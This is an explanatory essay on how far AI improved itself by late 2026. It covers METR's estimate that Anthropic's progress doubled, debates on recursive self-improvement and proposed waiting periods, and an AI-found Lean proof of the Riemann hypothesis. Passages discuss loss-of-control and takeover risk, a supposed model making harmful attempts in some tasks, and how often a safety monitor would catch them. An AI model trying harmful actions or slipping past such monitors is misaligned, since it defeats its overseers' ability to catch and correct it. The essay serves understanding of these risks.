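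Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Neither his warning nor Christiano's depended on a singularity having begun. A takeover in Christiano's sense requires systems that are capable enough and that people cannot stop, whatever growth curve produced them. The speed of progress still matters to Christiano because it determines how long people have to find a remedy. He had warned in September that a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could bring an irreversible loss of control, and in Toronto he said of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." AI systems could speed up that work sooner than other parts of AI development because it needs no new factories.

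## 2025 to 2026: how far AI now improves itself

By December 2026, AI was doing a large part of the work of AI research, and progress at one leading company had probably doubled in speed, but no system could build its successor without people. The executives who announced a singularity mainly cited theorems and security incidents, which don't show AI making better AI. AI companies' own records and outside tests of their models provide more direct evidence.

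| Stage | What people still do | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps researchers | Plan the work, hand out pieces of it and check the results | Routine at leading companies |
| AI does whole research tasks | Choose the problem and decide what counts as success | Exists, mostly for tasks a computer can grade |
| AI builds its successors without people | Nothing essential | Does not exist |

Even a system that ran without people might fall short of strong self-improvement, in which the method of improving gets better too. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the term "improver" for the part that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. If a fixed program retrains a coding agent every week on the agent's own successes, the agent may write better code each week, but the improver stays the same.

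### The work AI does at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

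Claude can also do whole tasks if someone sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

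That April, Anthropic published its first example of Claude carrying out an open-ended research project from start to finish. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, those results would mean scores of about 65% and 79%. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

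Judgment about what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise suggests that models are improving at a skill that people still supply. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researchers had gone wrong, and a Claude judge may favour Claude's way of thinking. Axios reported that in August 2026 people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computers.

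### From faster coding to faster progress

Writing code is only part of AI research. Suppose it takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project still needs 60% of the original time for everything else, plus 5% for the code, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. If the coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

The rest of the time goes on choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and checking the results. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude can do some of the checking, and in a retrospective test its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

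Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer work on those fixes for four years, so it did not gain four years of progress. In a METR survey, technical workers typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast in March 2026 but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to clawdbytes (2026).

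In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff that month, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold compared with having no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so extra work doesn't inflate the estimate, but Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

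An experiment should measure AI's effect on developers' speed better than a survey. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. METR collected the data between February and June 2025, when AI tools were much weaker than in 2026.

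METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable result. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR explained that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, a trial without them will underestimate its benefit. Many participants also now ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on one task no longer measured their speed well. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The 2025 slowdown is therefore not a good guide to current tools, but no equally clean experiment has replaced it.

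### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR also tests the models on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic also says the leading models' time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four.

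These three models alone suggest a slowdown, because the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and only three times in the second. This may be partly because the early doublings were unusually easy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty, so the recent doublings are better evidence of progress than the early ones.

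By spring 2026, METR had put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the longest its tasks could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR's tests of individual models show more clearly what AI still could not do. In June 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered on a more open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge projects lasting several weeks. In September METR found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's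 Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

High scores on general tests don't mean that a model can replace an employee either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the group's standard for its staff.

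### A doubled pace at one company

The best outside evidence on AI self-improvement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the detailed results are in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

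METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

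Companies were also buying more chips, so a faster pace alone would not show that AI was responsible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR's tentative guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI's help would be adding as much progress each year as about 0.8 years of work at the old pace.

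Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The redactions give more reason for uncertainty than for suspicion, since METR took no payment for the work and was free to state its main conclusions.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. The company reaches the threshold if progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's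 indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that AI systems may be less than a year from improving themselves without people. Both forecasts depend on the acceleration continuing to compound. If the pace doubled once and then stayed the same, it would not lead to an intelligence explosion.

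The published scores do not clearly distinguish these cases. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, part of the apparent acceleration was a gain that Anthropic could make only once, but the faster growth after the jump would still need explaining.

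In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson wrote that he now expected AI to take over AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he only moderately raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion after that point. An explosion requires more capable AI to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more effective research, and that research to yield still more capable AI. Davidson thought METR's findings strongly supported the first of these steps. They also counted against economists who had expected a shortage of computing power to cancel the benefit of extra labour immediately, though the shortage could still take effect later. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that the whole loop was still too weak to sustain its own acceleration.

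### What researchers expected in 2025

Many specialists had expected AI to take over more of their work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, shortly before the speed-up that METR measured. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many feared it would make every other risk worse or leave laws and institutions too little time to adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

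Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more doubtful. Some company researchers said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. A student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that believers tend to join the companies, and that companies have to impress investors. These pressures may explain the disagreement, but they do not show which group is right.

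The 20 out of 25 do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through searches for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. People who study self-improvement, or are willing to talk about it for an hour, are more likely than others to consider it important. Field and colleagues tried to include dissenters and do not claim to have found a consensus.

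The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having or recognising good ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder for AI. Anthropic's 2026 figures fit that distinction well, since Claude had become extremely good at running experiments while people still chose which problems to work on.

### Two sceptics and the later evidence

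In late 2025, Mohamed El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed the process Good described. He wrote that every experiment designed to produce it had brought modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. People had devised all the major new designs of the previous three years, and no leading model had invented a new architecture. Progress was also becoming more expensive. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

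The falling gains on MMLU are weak evidence, because gains must shrink as scores approach the 100% limit. El Louadi also presented a graph on which AI progress follows a smooth line without any acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and an established formula for how models improve with more of it, so it could not show an acceleration caused by AI's own research.

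His point about levelling off is stronger, since no system has yet kept improving itself for many generations without people. But he also argued that progress depended entirely on the resources people put in. That broader claim no longer holds if METR is right that AI, not extra computing for training, caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

In October 2026 Klainerman conceded more to the other side, accepting that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, searches for better algorithms, including some used in training the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software, and some of the changes can make it slightly better at later rewrites. Klainerman denied that such systems come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compared the problem to making a living cell from simple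 chemicals. After 70 years chemists can make many of the components, but they cannot get them to sustain one another.

The comparison is a useful warning that parts which work separately may fail together. Liu and colleagues describe a similar danger in self-improving software, where faulty feedback can mislead the improver and errors can build up from one round to the next. But AI companies already have a working research process staffed by people, so they do not have to build one from nothing. They can hand tasks to AI one at a time while people correct the mistakes.

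Klainerman also expected major advances that require new ideas to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future. Anthropic answers that such ideas are rare. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was one, but most progress since has come from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research for years without inventing a new framework. But it would not reach superintelligence if some later step required one, and Anthropic lists the lack of a new idea as one way progress could stall. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Klainerman's objection concerns a longer period.

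### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) accepts that AI cannot yet build its successors without people, but thinks it may soon be able to. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A company that had developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The restriction would apply only to capabilities work, so the company could presumably use the model for safety research in the meantime.

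The proposal puts a lower limit on the generation time. With a wait of 60 days, a company could go through at most six generations a year, and with 90 days at most four. By Ord's theorem, growth could then never become infinite by a definite date. It could still be extremely fast. If every generation doubled AI's capability, six generations would multiply it by 64. The rule would also be hard to apply, since a company could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant.

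Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. He assumed, generously, that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days. If it kept this wait throughout the period of rapid growth, Lifland estimates that the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

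Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

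In Lifland's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and the delay affects a single training run, whereas a waiting period would slow every generation. A six-week delay may therefore erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

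Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, far longer than America's lead, so he doubts restrictions in one country could be enough.

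## Late 2026: proofs that are verified but not understood

AI can produce something people cannot follow without building its own successors. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Computers confirmed it within days, but nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

### How a computer checks a proof nobody has read

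Mathematicians met a milder form of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border share a colour. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it could contain none of them.

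The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-color theorem meant relying partly on an experiment, because no person could go through the whole proof. But people did understand Appel and Haken's strategy and why each case mattered. They only lacked the time to work through the cases by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by rewriting the proof for Coq, a program that checks every logical step.

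Lean does the same job. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, a small core program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. One rule is that B follows from A and "A implies B". The kernel can apply these rules through millions of lines, and the result does not depend on how anyone found the proof or whether anyone understands it.

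People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the blog Xena, proposed four questions for any proof that an AI has written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

- Does the statement in Lean match the statement in ordinary mathematics?
- Does the code compile, meaning that a computer can process all of it without errors?
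- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem is harder than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. It looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed. No one could prove it, so this mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

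Long definitions make such mistakes harder to spot. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means in Lean, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

Kernel bugs are rarer, but developers found several in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, partly because AI had become very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running important proofs through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. He also wrote a checker with a proof of its own soundness. He had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to.

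### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. Some of its zeros, the points where it equals 0, lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part of s is ½.

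The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, which is 130 fewer. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never exceeds √x · ln(x) / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. For x = 1 million, that limit is about 550. For x = 1 trillion, it is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000. People can count primes up to a trillion without the hypothesis, but only a proof guarantees the limit for every larger number.

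Alpöge's argument comes from a method Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a zero repeated m times, there are at most d/m solutions. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with each zero repeated ten times allows at most 100 solutions.

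Repeated zeros have no obvious equivalent among the whole numbers, so nobody knew how to apply the method to the original hypothesis. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repetition with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge had set up the problem and steered the work towards Stepanov's method, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This is some evidence against Klainerman's expectation that new ideas would keep coming from people, although Claude's idea extends an existing method rather than replacing the framework.

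The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. It contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments to guide a reader. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four of Buzzard's questions favourably. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had checked it, so Alpöge could not have weakened it by accident. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have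 been proved sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that an independent kernel found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations behind it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who also checked the code, put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

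Alpöge published no readable paper. In his announcement, he wrote that a version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

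At five seconds a line, reading the code would take about 23,600 hours, or about eight years at eight hours a day. The reader might still not understand the argument, because it is possible to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones without seeing what the whole is for, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room can follow rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language.

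But people can still understand a very long proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model followed an account of Andrew Wiles's proof that mathematicians had published in 1995. Experts had understood that argument for decades before anyone translated it into Lean. The Riemann proof is different because the code came first and people had to work backwards from it to the ideas.

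### What people understood two weeks later

They started at once, mostly with help from AI. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. At five seconds a line, the readable edition would take 52 days to read instead of eight years. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition also passed all its checks.

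Rubinstein also wrote a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates using published theorems and reduces the inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. So a number theorist could now see how the last stage of the argument works, but had to trust Lean for most of what comes before it.

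Others produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes, and an interactive map that links the argument to the code. In Cambridge, the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to a packed lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

McBurnett adds that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to the Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number fields, though the result depended on three published theorems that no one had yet put into Lean. A method can be useful before anyone fully understands it. However, Axiom builds AI for mathematics, so this may show machines building on one another's work more than people learning from it.

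In two weeks, specialists made the proof far shorter and recovered part of its structure. The case is weak evidence that some thoughts are permanently closed to human minds, because the attempt to understand the proof had barely begun and was making progress. It is better evidence that human understanding can lag behind machine proof. Machines produced and checked the result in weeks, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expected extracting its ideas to take years.

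### A human-written proof that failed

A readable proof of the same theorem would show that the difficulty lay in Claude's proof rather than in the theorem. For a few hours, such a proof seemed to exist. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Vakil said that his colleague Brian Conrad had studied the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it.

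About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript was far from ready. About ninety volunteers and their AI agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements false as printed, according to McBurnett, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the false statements might be fixable slips, but that step is much more serious because proving it would be as hard as proving the hypothesis itself.

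So by the end of November, nobody had an independent human proof or knew whether the theorem has a short explanation. Many theorems have a long first proof and a much simpler later one. Alpöge expects the same here and thinks he may have built many poor choices into the argument. But a much simpler proof may not exist, because some true statements have no short proof.

The failure also shows that understanding an argument is no substitute for checking it. A leading expert had read Masullo's argument for months and thought it promising. Claude's argument was correct, although nobody had read it from beginning to end.

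### The year's other results

The Riemann proof came near the end of a year in which AI solved famous problems at an unprecedented rate. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that AI had helped solve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, in roughly three months. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Over the next 26 years, people working without AI solved only one.

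People understand some of these results much better than others. Over the summer, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Alpöge's post about it received 40 million views, according to TechSpot. Mathematicians can check such a counterexample with algebra by showing that the formulas meet the conjecture's condition but send two different points to the same place.

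In September OpenAI solved the other Millennium Prize Problem, Navier–Stokes, by showing that the equations for the flow of liquids and gases can break down. In October the company released 722 papers at once. Buzzard notes that about 290 results came with Lean code, but that in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. Three papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn because of a sign error.

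In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ranked three results that appeared on 20 November by how "digested" they were. A proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down came first, because it came with a paper people could read. A similar proof for fluids with friction and no outside force was second. Its paper still needed work, but its strategy was clear: find an approximate solution by computer, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was last because it existed only in Lean.

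A reader could follow a paper closely and still not know why the computer-checked proof works. Torres describes an October study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. This cannot happen with Alpöge's proof, which has no paper, but it could happen with any guide that AI helps to write. Yampolskiy had warned that machines might offer simple explanations that are false, and an explanation that fits a different proof comes close to that.

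The speed of these advances surprised people who followed them closely. In the autumn Tao had predicted that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. These errors give the unpredictability claim some support, but only the date was a surprise. Most number theorists had believed the hypothesis for generations, though they could not say how anyone would prove it, and thousands of published results assume it.

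Yudkowsky concluded instead that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test, including designing better AI. Proofs are ideal for training because a computer can check with certainty whether they are correct, but only some parts of AI research are as easy to grade.

### Whether a proof must be understood

Tao had foreseen the problem in a July lecture to the world's mathematicians. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the textbooks in its best form. In the past, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others, because nobody could write a long and correct proof without understanding it. Mathematicians could therefore reward whoever found a proof first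 and trust that the other stages would follow. AI breaks this connection because it speeds up finding and checking proofs much more than absorbing them.

He wants mathematicians to give less credit for finding proofs and more for explaining, refereeing and reworking them, which he calls "proof digestion". He also proposes a strict rule that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He thinks a proof that no human can explain should count as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

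Under this rule, Alpöge should have waited, since he admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. But waiting would also have had a drawback, because the shorter proof, the guides and Axiom's extension all began with the released code. The rule makes more sense as a standard for when a problem is finished than as a ban on releasing unfinished work. Tao himself responded to the release by noting that, in this case, mathematicians at least had a human author who could help them digest it.

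He also warns that a polished explanation can hide what matters. When people write up a difficult argument, they tend to leave signs of the difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apology for a clumsy step, which show readers where to slow down. An AI may present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones, making the explanation difficult to learn from even though it is easy to read.

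In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) go further and distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. They think a genuine solution requires both, so they regard OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as only an answer, like the "42" that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives to the question of life, the universe and everything. They accept that an intelligible argument without valid steps is no better, as Masullo's manuscript later illustrated.

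In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a traditional proof lets people see for themselves that a theorem is true, while someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because the code passed Lean's kernel is relying on programs and computers. This is true, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Few mathematicians have checked Wiles's proof themselves, and most accept it because experts did. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on Alpöge's code, but only a specialist can repeat an expert's reading.

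The result also has immediate uses, so "empty" is too strong. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to be correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof removes that condition, and no one needs to understand the proof to benefit. The 42 in the novel is useless because nobody knows what the question was, whereas mathematicians had stated Riemann's question precisely and knew much of what would follow from the answer.

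De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what is still missing. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely because they expected it to bring new ideas about prime numbers, and knowing only that the hypothesis is true does not give them those ideas. Whether to call the code a "proof" before they have them is partly a matter of definition and does not affect whether the hypothesis is true.

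Alpöge and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect understanding to follow, and the work of late November gives them some support. But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case. It was the most famous problem in mathematics, so dozens of specialists set aside their other work to study the proof. Few of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October will attract so much attention. Tao expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can explain them, even if people could eventually understand every one.

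### Machines that people cannot read

Nobody needs to understand Claude to trust its proof, because the kernel checks the proof itself. That approach does not work for Claude's behaviour. Even Buzzard's question about the statement has no good answer in that case, since nobody has precisely defined what it would mean for a language model to be safe in every situation. People who want to know what a model will do therefore have to test it or look inside it.

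Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks. They can try to explain all of a network's mechanisms, or settle for translating parts of its internal activity into text.

Such a translation is roughly like a guide to a long proof. A short text can describe what a model seems to be planning, but it omits most of the network's activity and may lack words for distinctions that only the model uses. No kernel can confirm that the translation is right, either. If a tool describes some activity as "planning to hide an error", researchers can check whether the model then hides one, and whether suppressing the activity stops the behaviour. Such experiments can build confidence in a tool, but they cannot cover every case.

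A company could use such translations to monitor its models, but even a fairly accurate monitor could raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks and tries to do something harmful in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would miss five attempts and raise about 10,000 false alarms. People would have to investigate more than 100 false alarms for each harmful attempt it caught. Such a monitor would still be useful alongside other safeguards, but it would not be reliable enough to use alone.

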